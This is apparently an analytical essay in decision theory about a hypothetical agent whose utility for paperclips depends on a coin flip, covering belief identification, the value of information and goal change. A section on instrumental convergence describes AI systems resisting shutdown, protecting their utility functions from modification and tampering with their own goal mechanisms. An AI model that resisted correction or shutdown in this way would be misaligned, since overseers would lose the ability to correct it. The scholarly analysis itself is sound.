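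Suppose an agent considers every probability of heads from 0.4 to 0.6 and judges an act by its lowest expected utility in that range. It chooses among acts that yield h paperclips on heads and s stamps on tails, where each paperclip and each stamp has utility 1. If h is less than s, heads is the worse result, so the lowest expected utility is 0.6h + 0.4s, and an extra paperclip is worth 1.5 stamps. If h is greater than s, the lowest is 0.4h + 0.6s, and an extra paperclip is worth only two-thirds of a stamp. The exchange rate changes where h equals s, for example at 50 paperclips and 50 stamps. An observer can infer from this change that the agent values 50 paperclips on heads as much as 50 stamps on tails. If a paperclip had utility 0.556 on heads and a stamp had utility 5 on tails, the rate would change at 90 paperclips and 10 stamps.

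Rescaling no longer works because it would have to work for every probability in the range. Say we multiply the probability of heads by x and that of tails by y. The results must still add up to 1 at both ends of the range:

0.4x + 0.6y = 1
0.6x + 0.4y = 1.

The only solution is x = y = 1. A single probability would give only one equation, with infinitely many solutions. Baccelli proves more generally that the beliefs are fully identified if they include as many linearly independent probability distributions (none is a weighted sum of the others) as there are states. The proof assumes that utilities don't also vary with the act, an assumption that no choice could confirm. It also covers some agents that influence the states, because their probabilities differ from one act to another. Drèze had used agents of this kind to solve the problem.

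With the coin-dependent function, choices involving only paperclips wouldn't let an observer distinguish the cautious agent from one that maximises expected utility with a 0.4 probability of heads. Any number of paperclips is worth at least 0 on heads and at most 0 on tails, so tails is never the better result. The cautious agent would therefore always use 0.4 as its probability of heads, and the two agents would choose identically. To tell them apart, the observer needs choices that involve stamps, or something else that can make tails the better result. Mononen's condition, full-dimensional uncertainty, rules out cases like the paperclip-only one. It requires that whenever one act is better than another in some states and worse in others, the agent's uncertainty about those states can show up in its choices.

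This remedy changes the agent, because an agent that judges acts by the worst probability in a range violates independence, which the original agent satisfies. Baccelli also doubts that such a range measures belief alone, since it may partly express how much the agent dislikes uncertainty. He still concludes that choices alone can't identify the beliefs of an agent that maximises expected utility with a single probability and can't influence the coin.

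### Is there a belief to find?

One response is that the agent has a definite belief, but that we need evidence other than its choices to discover it. Baccelli imagines that Mr Smith is a surgeon and that his wife wants his opinion before she agrees to the operation. Knowing that his bets fit every probability between 0 and 1 doesn't help her. In Mononen's example, a government that wants more people to wear seat belts should redesign the belts if people find them uncomfortable, but run an information campaign if people think that only reckless drivers crash. In both cases, someone needs to know the belief for a purpose other than predicting its holder's choices. Baccelli concludes that economists, who officially treat preferences as patterns of choice, must relax that restriction if they want to identify beliefs. Nau had gone further and held that true probabilities make sense only as something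 we take for granted at the start and learn from what people tell us.

The other response is that the probability in the formula is a convention. Karni calls the assumption that utility doesn't vary with the state a convention, since the axioms don't imply it and it makes no difference to choices. According to Tsakas, some early theorists saw no problem here, because the products of probability and utility predict choices between acts whether or not the probabilities match anyone's actual beliefs. On this view, we could describe every agent that maximises expected utility as giving heads a probability of 1/2, as long as it cares about both results. A coin-dependent agent with p at 0.8 would then have the utilities 1.6n and −0.4n. Wei Dai's decision theory, which lets an agent have utilities over several world programs at once, also allows agents with no separate probabilities.

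The convention still works when the agents learn something. If they receive evidence that is twice as likely if the coin landed heads, the first agent's probability of heads rises from 0.5 to about 0.67, and the second's from 0.9 to about 0.95. Both will now trade one extra paperclip on heads for two extra on tails. Their choices will stay the same however much evidence they receive, as long as they agree on how strongly it favours heads.

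Mrs Smith would still be right to want more than a convention. To use her husband's opinion, she has to combine his probability with her own utilities, and she can't do that if she knows only the product of his probability and his utilities. The convention is adequate for predicting what an agent will choose, but it doesn't give other people a probability they can use in their own decisions.

### When the function is written down

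We were given the coin-dependent function as a formula rather than inferring it from a record of choices. If beliefs are real, that formula is the extra evidence an observer needs. The agent's choices give the products of probability and utility, 0.5n and −0.5n, and the formula gives the utilities, n and −n. Dividing the products by the utilities gives each result of the flip a probability of 1/2, without requiring impossible choices or unreliable witnesses.

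Reading the agent's program can reveal its beliefs about the coin only if the program computes its choices from the function we read. If the program stores only the weights 0.5 and −0.5, reading it tells us no more than watching the agent choose. Before calling a stored number labelled "probability of heads" a belief, we would want to see that evidence about the coin changes it, and that the program uses the same number when it bets stamps on the flip.

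If the probability is a convention, then a 0.5 probability of heads with utilities n on heads and −n on tails describes the same preferences as a 0.9 probability of heads with utilities 0.556n and −5n. The −5n therefore does not show that the second agent hates paperclips on tails more than the first does.

But the two programs respond differently to being edited. Suppose the second program's owner decides that 0.9 is overconfident and changes it to 0.5 without changing the utilities. The expected utility of making 100 paperclips regardless of the coin falls from 0 to about −222, and the program will now give up almost nine paperclips on heads to avoid making one on tails. The same correction would not change the first program, which already uses 0.5. So even someone who regards the split between probability and utility as a convention has to know which split a program uses before changing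 only the probabilities or only the utilities.

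## Choice before and after the coin is seen

If we know the agent's utilities and its probability p of heads, we can work out how it will act without seeing the coin, and how much it would give up to see the coin first. As we saw, making n paperclips however the coin landed is worth (2p − 1) · n. This value is 0 for every n if the coin is fair, rises with n if p is above 1/2, and falls if p is below. At p = 0.3, for example, each extra paperclip subtracts 0.4. Because every paperclip changes the value by the same amount, the best choice is to make the maximum of 100 if heads is more likely, and none if tails is.

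The same formula describes a simple bet. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow consider someone who can bet $1 on a horse called Red Rum, gaining $1 if the horse wins and losing $1 if it doesn't. If the probability of a win is p, the bet is worth 2p − 1, and not betting is worth 0. Each paperclip the agent makes without looking is in effect an even-money bet on heads.

### What a look is worth

Suppose the agent has enough steel for 100 paperclips and can't turn paperclips back into steel. With a fair coin, committing to any number of paperclips before looking has an expected utility of 0. Looking first lets the agent make 100 on heads and none on tails, for an expected utility of 50, so the look is worth 50.

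For any p, looking first is worth 100p. Committing now is worth 0 if p is at most 1/2, because the agent will make nothing, and 100(2p − 1) if p is higher. Subtracting gives the value of the look:

100p − 0 = 100p if p is at most 1/2
100p − 100(2p − 1) = 100(1 − p) if p is higher.

In both cases, looking is worth 100 times the smaller of p and 1 − p. That smaller value is the probability that the agent would choose wrongly without looking, and a wrong choice, whether making 100 paperclips on tails or none on heads, gives it 100 less utility than the right one. Looking is worth nothing to a plain maximiser, since it would make 100 paperclips anyway.

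A less reliable source is worth less. Suppose a witness reports the result and is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever way the coin landed. If the coin is fair, she says "heads" half the time. When she does, the agent's probability of heads rises to 0.8, and making 100 paperclips is worth 60. When she says "tails", the probability falls to 0.2 and the agent makes none. Her report is therefore worth 0.5 · 60 + 0.5 · 0 = 30.

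| Probability of heads | Committing now | Seeing the coin first | Hearing the witness first | Value of seeing | Value of hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 10 | 0 |

The witness's report is worthless when p is 0.9 because it would not change the agent's choice. If she said "tails", the agent's probability of heads would drop only to about 0.69, and the agent would still make 100 paperclips. Her report has value only if p is between 0.2 and 0.8.

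This differs from a result that Frank Ramsey sketched in the 1920s and that Skyrms found among Ramsey's unpublished papers (*The Value of Knowledge*). Ramsey considered evidence that only shifts the probability of an unknown proposition, as the witness does, and showed that any such shift has positive value. But he assumed that the agent's options vary continuously and that the best one never lies at an end of the range, so his agent would adjust its choice a little after every piece of evidence. The coin-dependent agent jumps from 0 paperclips to 100 when p passes 1/2, so evidence that leaves p on the same side of 1/2 makes no difference to it.

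### Good's theorem

Free information does not lower the agent's expected utility in any of these cases. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, in general, making a free observation before choosing never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises it. He was answering A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer probabilities based on more evidence if those based on less are also correct relative to the evidence they use. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea behind Good's proof back to Ramsey's notes, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Savage's 1954 book.

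The proof compares two ways of adding up the same numbers. For each possible result k of the observation and each act j, let g(k, j) be what that result contributes to the act's expected utility:

g(k, j) = Σ P(s) · P(k given s) · U(act j in state s),

where the sum runs over the states s. An agent that chooses now must pick one act for all the results, so the best it can get is the largest total Σ g(k, j) for a single j. If it observes first, it can pick the largest g(k, j) separately for each k and add those up. The second sum can't be smaller than the first, because the agent could always pick the same act each time. With a fair coin, making 100 paperclips contributes 50 on heads and −50 on tails, and making none contributes 0 on both. The best single act therefore totals 0, while the best contributions taken separately total 50 + 0 = 50.

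An observation has positive value when no single act is among the best after every result. Torsell's condition is slightly too broad, since it gives the observation positive value unless the set of best acts is the same for every result. If p is 0.8 and the witness says "tails", the agent's probability of heads falls to 1/2, where every number of paperclips is equally good. If she says "heads", only 100 is best. The two sets differ, but the agent can make 100 paperclips in both cases without loss, so her report has no value.

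Good worked within Savage's theory, which requires utilities to be state-independent. The coin-dependent agent violates this requirement if outcomes are numbers of paperclips, but Good's proof still applies. The proof uses the utility of an act in a state, which can vary with the state in any way. It needs the agent's probabilities and utilities, but not Savage's method of deriving them from the agent's choices.

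Skyrms makes the other assumptions explicit. Looking must not change the state or the acts available afterwards. He illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, but lights it to check that it is dry and so uses it up. For our agent, looking must not turn the coin over or use up the steel.

The agent must also expect to update its probabilities correctly on what it sees and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who is about to receive a mindworm that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. If our agent expected to mistake heads for tails and tails for heads, looking first would lead it to make 100 paperclips only on tails. With a fair coin, looking first would have an expected utility of −50, so the agent should commit now instead.

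Learning the result must not change how much an act is worth in a given state, either. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who would enjoy the novel more as long as they don't know who the villain is. They rationally decline a free plot summary because it would spoil the novel. This problem doesn't arise for the coin-dependent agent, because its utility function has no term for suspense or for anything else about what it knows.

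The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which values an act by how good the news of performing it would be. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1 million in an opaque box only if she predicted that you would take that box and leave a visible $1,000 behind. Skyrms supposes that she offers you a look inside first and that her predictions remain reliable for people who accept. An evidential decision theorist would refuse, because they know they would take both boxes after looking, and that is evidence that the opaque box is empty. The coin example has no predictor, and deciding to look is no evidence of how the coin landed, so evidential decision theory gives the same advice as Savage's theory.

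Ahmed and Salow give a stranger counterexample. A clock has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, and you can judge the hand's position only to within one step either way. If it points to 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so your evidence favours the wrong answer about whether the number is odd or even, and the same happens at every position. Suppose the hand points to an odd number exactly when the coin landed heads. An agent that looked would make no paperclips on heads and 100 on tails, which gives an expected utility of −50.

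One objection is that you can always tell what your evidence is, so you could work out that only position 53 would have given you these three possibilities. Ahmed and Salow reply that this assumption is far from obvious, and that the advice to look before leaping should not depend on it. The difficulty doesn't arise if the agent sees the coin or reads a report of either "heads" or "tails", since it can't confuse one with the other.

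They replace Good's advice with "make your act depend on the answer to a question". The coin-dependent agent can do this by looking at the coin, or by connecting the factory to a sensor that starts production only if the coin shows heads. The second option is also worth 50, even if the agent never finds out the result.

### Why the agent keeps its steel

With a fair coin the agent is indifferent between making 100 paperclips now and making none, but it may still refuse a small payment to do one or the other. Suppose it will see the coin tomorrow, and someone offers it 10 stamps, each worth 1 to it whichever way the coin landed, to run the factory today. Accepting is worth 0 + 10 = 10 and waiting is worth 50, so it refuses. It also refuses 10 stamps to let someone destroy the steel. It would need at least 50 stamps to accept either offer.

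If the agent makes m paperclips today and keeps the rest of the steel, it will still end up with 100 on heads but will be left with m on tails. Its expected utility is then 100p − (1 − p) · m, so each early paperclip lowers expected utility by 1 − p. If it instead gives up the steel for m paperclips, it can make only 100 − m on heads, so each paperclip it gives up lowers expected utility by p. With a fair coin, both losses are 0.5 per paperclip. At p = 0.9, an early paperclip lowers expected utility by only 0.1, and 10 stamps are just enough to make the agent indifferent between running the factory today and waiting.

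This also answers the objection in the LessWrong thread about why an agent should care now about what will motivate it later. The agent keeps its steel because of its current utility function. It already values paperclips if the coin landed heads, and it doesn't yet know how the coin landed.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the steel is likely enough to survive the night. If the steel has probability q of being lost overnight, waiting is worth 100p · (1 − q). With a fair coin, this is still better than committing as long as the steel has any chance of surviving. At p = 0.9, the agent compares 90(1 − q) from waiting with 80 from committing now, and waits only if q is below 1/9.

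Good's theorem doesn't justify waiting forever. It compares choosing now with choosing after an observation, so it assumes that the agent will choose once the observation is made. Skyrms points out that if free information kept arriving and an agent always waited for more, it would never act. An agent that consulted an endless line of unreliable witnesses would make no paperclips, even if the coin had landed heads.

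### Carrying out the plan

Before seeing the coin, the agent can plan to make h paperclips on heads and t on tails. This plan is worth p · h − (1 − p) · t. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, the best plan is h = 100 and t = 0. Once the agent sees heads, making h paperclips is worth h, so it still wants to make 100. Once it sees tails, making t paperclips is worth −t, so it still wants to make none.

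The same holds for the witness, or for any other evidence satisfying Good's assumptions. The contribution g(k, j) equals the probability of result k multiplied by the expected utility of act j after the agent has learned k. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change which act ranks highest. The best plan therefore prescribes, for each result, an act that the agent will consider best when it gets that result. The agent has no reason to commit itself beforehand or to pay to change the plan afterwards.

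This depends on the utility function staying the same. If a mechanism will overwrite the plain maximiser's utility function on tails, the maximiser can't rely on its later self to carry out its best plan, which is to make 100 paperclips whether the coin lands heads or tails.

It also depends on the agent trusting the way its beliefs will change. Skyrms expresses this trust as the condition that, given that your later probability for a statement will be x, your present probability for it should also be x. Your present probability is therefore the average of the later ones you expect. The witness satisfies this with a fair coin, since 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.5. Ulysses breaks the condition because he expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are safe and doesn't think his being convinced would make them any safer, so he has himself tied up. Skyrms reports that an agent is open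 to a Dutch book made up of bets at different times if and only if it breaks the condition.

Like Ulysses, a coin-dependent agent could have reason to restrict its own later choices. Suppose it gives heads a probability of 0.4, and somebody is going to convince it that the coin landed heads, whether it did or not. If it keeps its steel, it will make 100 paperclips on either result, which has an expected utility of −20 by its present probabilities. It would therefore be better off throwing the steel away now, even though its utility function isn't going to change.

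Another condition is that what happens after one result must not depend on what the agent would do after the other. The agent can choose h and t separately because, in the plan's value, h appears only in the term for heads and t only in the term for tails. If the number of paperclips on tails depended partly on what the agent would have done on heads, h would appear in both terms. The best plan might then require an action on heads that the agent would no longer want to take once it had seen heads.

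### Learning what one wants

The agent acts rather like someone finding out their own tastes. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Adaptive Utility*, complain that the usual theory lets people change their probabilities, but not their utilities, when they get new information. They propose a theory in which people learn about their utility functions too.

Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, develops the idea with the example of someone buying fruit for lunch, who has often eaten apples but has never tried a banana. Houlding represents what this person doesn't know by a "state of mind" θ, which fixes their true preferences. They can't choose θ, but they can have probabilities for it. The adaptive utility of a reward r is then its average utility over the possible states of mind:

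adaptive utility of r = Σ P(θ) · u(r given θ).

If θ is the result of the coin flip, the adaptive utility of n paperclips is p · n + (1 − p) · (−n) = (2p − 1) · n, which is the formula we started with. When the agent learns that a fair coin landed heads, this function changes from 0 to n. On Houlding's account, as in the coin example, learning changes only the agent's beliefs about θ, though somebody who considered only paperclips might conclude that the agent's tastes had changed. Houlding also observes that in a single decision we could regard adaptive utility as a special kind of state-dependent utility, because θ affects what a reward is worth without affecting which reward the person gets.

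For a single decision, the theory recommends the same choice as if the average were the person's known utility function. The theory makes a difference when there are several decisions, because an early one may teach the person something useful for later ones. In *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (1987), Cyert and DeGroot treat early exploration as an investment in information. The fruit buyer might try a banana today to make better choices for the rest of the year. Our agent can't learn anything about the coin by making a trial paperclip, and doing so lowers its expected utility by 1 − p if it is going to see the coin later anyway.

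The average makes sense only if the possible utility functions share a scale, which was the problem with n and −10n earlier. Houlding requires the person to be able to compare rewards under different states of mind, using gambles that determine both the state of mind and the reward. Nobody could play such a gamble, but the coin-dependent function doesn't need one because it already has a common scale.

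The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a related problem in her book *Transformative Experience*. If you have never eaten Vegemite, you don't know what it is like, so you don't know how much utility it has for you, and it seems you can't calculate whether to try it. Richard Pettigrew replies in *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* with a simpler case, in which you can choose to enter a room where you will either receive £5 or lose £5. We could equally say that you don't know your utility for entering, or that you know the utility of gaining £5 and of losing £5 but don't know which state you are in. If the two are equally likely and each pound counts the same, entering has an expected utility of 0. The coin-dependent agent faces the same choice when it decides whether to commit to 5 paperclips with a fair coin.

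Vegemite is harder, because you may be unable to list the possible tastes. Pettigrew suggests leaving the tastes out and using only the utilities:

V(A) = Σ u · P(my utility for A is u),

where the sum runs over all the values u that the utility could have. For the coin-dependent agent, "my utility for making 100 paperclips is 100" is true in exactly the worlds where the coin landed heads, and "my utility for making 100 paperclips is −100" in exactly those where it landed tails. The formula gives 100p − 100(1 − p), the same answer as before. An uncertain utility has become an uncertain fact about the world.

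Commenting on the post, Paul accepts that this solution is formally available but doubts that it is good enough for decisions such as whether to have a child. People normally make such decisions by imagining what their lives would be like, and a probability distribution over numbers doesn't help them do that. Her objection has little force for the coin, because the agent knows what 100 paperclips would be worth to it on heads and on tails without having to experience anything first.

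Paul and Pettigrew agree that some experiences can change what you value, not just reveal it. For example, you may prefer your friends' company to your child's before you become a parent, and your child's afterwards. You would then have two utility functions, whereas the coin-dependent agent has only one. Pettigrew thinks orthodox decision theory needs a substantial extension to handle two, because it isn't clear that only the present one should count.

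## Whether the holder is still a paperclip maximiser

The coin-dependent agent keeps the same utility function throughout, but if the coin landed tails, it wants no paperclips to exist. Whether it is still a paperclip maximiser depends on whether we mean that its utility function fits the definition, that it behaves like a paperclip maximiser, or that an ordinary paperclip maximiser could turn into it.

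### What the definition excludes

If a paperclip maximiser is an agent whose utility rises with the number of paperclips, n, in every world, then the coin-dependent agent is not one. In a world where the coin landed tails, going from 10 paperclips to 11 lowers its utility from −10 to −11. Having consistent preferences doesn't make it a paperclip maximiser, because an agent with utility −n in every world also has consistent preferences, and nobody would call that agent a paperclip maximiser.

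We might try to relax the definition. Petersen points out that the goal of maximising paperclips leaves open what counts as one, such as staples, paperclips only 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that nobody could use because the machine has turned all the paper and people into more of them. A machine that counted only usable paperclips would value the same piece of wire differently depending on facts elsewhere in the world, but it would still seem to be a paperclip maximiser. We could perhaps say the same of an agent with utility n on heads and 0 on tails, since it counts paperclips only if the coin landed heads. The coin-dependent function goes further, because a way of counting can ignore a new paperclip but can't make the total fall whenever somebody produces one.

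### When the coin stays hidden

In everyday speech, we often attribute goals to an agent based on what it does. Armstrong uses a similar informal test, in which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals.

Let p be 0.8, and suppose the agent can never see the coin. Making n paperclips regardless of the coin is then worth (2p − 1) · n = 0.6n. The same factor applies to gambles unrelated to the coin. If a roulette wheel gives an even chance of 100 paperclips or 20, the gamble is worth 60 to a plain maximiser and 36 to the coin-dependent agent, while 50 paperclips for certain are worth 50 to the first and 30 to the second. Because every act whose outcome doesn't depend on the coin is worth 0.6 times as much to the coin-dependent agent, both agents rank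 all such acts in the same order. Given a factory, or a shovel and some iron ore, the coin-dependent agent will make as many paperclips as it can, so it passes Armstrong's test.

It will also share many of the plain maximiser's intermediate aims. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess robot that tries to stop people from unplugging it, since it can't win games while unplugged. The robot also seeks money and computing power so that it can play better. An agent that expects to make 100 paperclips, worth 60 to it, has the same kind of reason to stay plugged in and look for more wire.

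We can tell the two agents apart with the test from earlier, a free offer of extra paperclips if the coin landed tails. At p = 0.8, an offer of 10 is worth 2 to the plain maximiser and −2 to the coin-dependent agent, so the first accepts and the second refuses, although neither has seen the coin. Offering the 10 paperclips on heads wouldn't separate them, because it would be worth 8 to both.

An observer could also check whether the agent tries to find out how an old coin landed. At p = 0.8, seeing the coin before choosing is worth 20 to the coin-dependent agent and nothing to the plain maximiser, so an agent that spends resources on finding out probably isn't a plain maximiser. The two behave alike only if the coin is out of reach, or if finding it would take more resources than seeing it is worth.

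Their likeness also depends on what the agent believes. At p = 0.2, making n paperclips regardless is worth −0.6n, so an agent with the same utility function would look like a paperclip minimiser. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a more extreme case of a misleading label, in which a robot is programmed to find things that appear blue and shoot them with a laser. According to the post, it was a mistake to call this a blue-minimising robot, because it isn't minimising anything. The coin-dependent agent does have a goal, but a label based on its behaviour reflects both that goal and its belief about the coin. We know the goal here because somebody wrote the utility function into the agent, which makes the function prescriptive in Armstrong's terms, and not just a summary of the agent's preferences.

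### Whether a plain maximiser would adopt the function

Suppose a plain maximiser has steel for 100 paperclips and can replace its utility function with the coin-dependent one. The coin is fair, and the agent will see the result before making anything. It will make 100 paperclips if it keeps its function and an average of 50 if it switches, the same figures as for the mechanism described earlier that overwrites a plain maximiser's function on tails. It therefore refuses to switch. If it also valued a stamp as much as a paperclip, it would switch only if it received more than 50 stamps for doing so.

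The expected loss of paperclips from switching depends on the probability of heads and on whether the agent will see the coin afterwards. The table gives the expected number of paperclips, the only thing the plain maximiser cares about.

| Probability of heads | Keep the function | Switch, then see the coin | Switch, never see the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | Anything from 0 to 100 |
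| 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 100 |

At p = 0.8, the agent loses nothing by switching if the coin stays hidden. But it should expect that after switching it will want to look for the coin and will give up as much as 20 in utility to see it. At p = 0.2, a plain maximiser that had to switch would hope to see the coin afterwards, because otherwise it would make no paperclips.

The plain maximiser's refusal is an instance of Bostrom's point that replacing a goal usually makes that goal less likely to be achieved. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) concluded that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to test the idea on agents with randomly selected desires, and found a bias towards preserving those desires.

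*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) made the argument's conditions precise. It concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and evaluates the future with its current utility function. If our plain maximiser did not anticipate that a new function would change what it makes, it would expect 100 paperclips either way and might switch for a single stamp.

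Suppose instead that it evaluated each future with whatever function it would have by then. It would still reject the coin-dependent function, which would give it an average utility of 50 instead of 100, but it would adopt a function that assigned a million to every outcome. A commenter on *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* observed that such agents would want to immediately change their goals to ones that are very easy to achieve.

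*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also concludes that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function if it evaluates the change with its present one. It adds that a modification must bring a strict improvement, since otherwise it is not worth the effort. The agent therefore keeps its function in the table's case where p is 0.8 and the coin stays hidden, because switching would leave the expected number of paperclips at 100.

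An agent may still switch if refusing would be worse by its current values. One of Omohundro's examples is a defeated military system that accepts changes which preserve some of its goals, because the alternative is destruction. Suppose someone threatens to melt down the plain maximiser's steel unless it adopts the coin-dependent function. If the probability that they carry out the threat is r, refusing is worth 100 · (1 − r) and switching is worth 50. The maximiser switches when r is above 1/2.

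The coin-dependent agent has equally good reason not to become a plain maximiser. Suppose the coin is fair and the agent will see how it lands. By its current function, keeping that function has an expected utility of 50, while becoming a plain maximiser, which would make 100 paperclips regardless, has an expected utility of 0. But once the agent knows for certain that the coin landed heads, the same acts are best under both functions. It could then delete the part of its function that deals with tails, perhaps to save memory, and become a paperclip maximiser by the strict definition with no loss of utility under its old function.

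### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute that rational agents must protect their goals. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, they argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has. While it has the goal, it hasn't yet failed to achieve it, and by the time it fails, it no longer has the goal. Their argument concerns only means-rationality, which is about choosing suitable means to one's ends, and not whether the ends are reasonable.

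A critic in the discussion of the paper replied with a simplified version of one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She knows this but doesn't press it. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so leaving it unfinished isn't irrational. But the critic thinks she was irrational not to press the button on the first day, because she still wanted the wall to be blue and knew she wouldn't finish it without keeping the goal.

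Southan answered other critics by narrowing the claim. He accepted that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and said he wasn't predicting that AIs would change their goals, only claiming that they could do so without being instrumentally irrational.

For the plain maximiser, the critic's side seems right. Its utility function ranks whole worlds by how many paperclips exist in the end, including worlds in which it later has a different function. When it decides whether to switch, it is choosing between 100 paperclips and an average of 50. Choosing the 50 fails to maximise expected utility at that moment, whatever the agent wants afterwards. The argument from timing is stronger if a goal matters to an agent only while the agent has it. Another commenter compared two actions that each make 10 paperclips, one of which also gives the agent a new goal about cakes. An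 agent that counts only the paperclips it makes in the next step is indifferent between them, but one that counts all the paperclips it will ever make is not.

### Why care now about what one will want later?

The objection in the LessWrong thread that prompted the coin example also assumed that agents protect their present goals. The objector said that an agent whose utility function is going to change doesn't care what it will value in the future, except as a means to what it values now. It is like a player who gets one move in a chess game against its future selves. The objector saw no reason why an agent that is temporarily uncertain about its utility function should be different. If nothing moves it to maximise paperclips now, it has no reason to care that something will move it to maximise them later. It would care only if it had what the objector called a recursive utility function,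 which gives it utility for maximising its utility function in the abstract.

The reply was that the agent's function is stable and it lacks only information about the coin. This matters because of a dilemma that Petersen draws from Hume. If an agent changes its final goal for a reason, the old goal must have failed to meet some standard, and that standard was its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent hasn't learned anything. Petersen thinks that agents can sometimes escape this dilemma by making their goals more coherent. The coin-dependent agent doesn't need to escape it, because when it sees tails and starts to avoid making paperclips, it is applying the same coin-dependent function it had from the start.

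An agent on the other side of the dilemma, the "blank agent", would really have no motive yet. It assigns a utility of 0 to every number of paperclips whichever way the coin landed, but tomorrow a mechanism will give it the utility function n if the coin landed heads and −n if it landed tails.

With a fair coin, the blank agent and the coin-dependent agent are both indifferent between making 100 paperclips without looking and making none, so the objector is right that the coin-dependent agent has no reason to make paperclips without looking. But suppose both agents also value stamps at 1 each, and someone offers them a stamp to destroy their steel today. The blank agent accepts, since it doesn't care now what it will be able to make tomorrow. The coin-dependent agent, as we saw, would want at least 50 stamps. It would also trade as many as 50 stamps to see the coin before choosing, while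 the blank agent wouldn't trade any.

An agent with the objector's recursive function would also keep its steel if it expected to receive the same new function as the blank agent. But it would prefer that someone tamper with the mechanism to give it a function that any outcome would satisfy. The coin-dependent agent wouldn't see this as an improvement, because it cares about the coin and the paperclips, not how satisfied it will be.

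Someone in the thread also claimed that an AI which expects to learn its utility function tomorrow is willing to wait even if it mildly discounts the future, whereas a pure maximiser isn't. Suppose that a paperclip made tomorrow counts for 5 per cent less than one made today. The pure maximiser starts now because making 100 paperclips is worth 100 today and only 95 tomorrow. The coin-dependent agent expects 0 from starting now and 0.5 · 95 = 47.5 from waiting to see the coin, so it leaves the factory off until tomorrow.

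## When the agent can influence the coin or the report of it

Until now, the coin had already landed and the agent couldn't touch it. Suppose instead that somebody will flip the coin tomorrow, and that today the agent can file down one side to make heads more or less likely. The probability of a state s then depends on the act A, so the expected utility of an act becomes

EU(A) = Σ P(s given A) · u(A(s)).

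The agent now has to compare the whole set of worlds in which the coin lands heads with the whole set in which it lands tails. None of its earlier choices required this.

### The zero point of each branch

If we add 100 to the utility of every outcome on tails, U(tails, n) becomes 100 − n instead of −n. As we saw with the score, adding a constant in one state doesn't change any choice as long as the agent can't change p.

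If the agent can file the coin to change p, the probability of heads, the constant added to the tails utility affects what it does. Suppose the agent will see the result before it makes any paperclips. Under the original function, it can get 100 on heads and 0 on tails, so its expected utility is 100p. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 10, so the agent would give up as many as 10 stamps to do it. Under the shifted function, it can get 100 on either result, so its expected utility is 100 whatever p is, and it has no reason to file the coin. If we had added 300 instead, it could get 300 on tails and would give up as many as 20 stamps to lower p from 0.5 to 0.4.

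All three agents want 100 paperclips on heads and none on tails. The original agent prefers heads only because of where we set the zero point on tails. A designer who lets an agent influence the coin therefore has to choose two numbers for each branch, a unit and a zero point. The units determine how many paperclips on heads the agent would give up to avoid one on tails, and the zero points determine which result of the flip it prefers.

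### Moral hazard

Economists call this moral hazard. For example, generous fire insurance may make homeowners careless, or even lead some to burn their houses down. Baccelli's *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (2019) describes how Drèze used moral hazard to separate beliefs from utilities, since an agent's efforts to change the odds can reveal something that its bets on a fixed coin can't.

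The two agents that made the same choices about a coin they couldn't influence would choose differently if they could influence it. One gives heads a probability of 0.5 and has the utilities n for heads and −n for tails, while the other gives heads 0.9 and has the utilities 0.556n and −5n. If both will see the result before making paperclips and are offered the chance to replace the coin with a two-headed one, the agent that considers the coin fair would pay up to 50 stamps, while the agent that already expects heads would pay at most 10.

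This choice alone doesn't show what an agent believes, because the zero points could also differ. An agent that thinks the coin is fair but has utility 80 − n on tails would also give up at most 10 stamps. The observer could distinguish it from the agent that expects heads by offering a replacement coin that everyone knows is fair. The agent with 80 − n would see no difference between the coins, while the agent that expects heads would want 8 stamps to accept the replacement.

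In their survey for the *Handbook of Utility Theory*, Drèze and Rustichini claimed that an agent's choices identify its probabilities and the "units and origins of the utilities" exactly when the agent believes it can influence the probability of every state. Baccelli shows that this condition is not enough. In his counterexample, the agent can change the probability of each of three states, but two of them always stay equally likely. Halving the probability of one of these two states and raising that of the other by half leaves every choice the same if the utilities are adjusted to compensate. The counterexample does not apply to a coin, because with only two states, such a fixed link between their probabilities would leave the agent no influence over them.

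Baccelli's other objection does apply to the coin. The observer learns how likely the agent thinks heads is given what it does to the coin, but may not learn how likely it thinks heads would be if it left the coin alone. Drèze and Rustichini also accepted that their approach is useless for states the agent can't influence, such as the weather, and a coin that landed yesterday is such a state.

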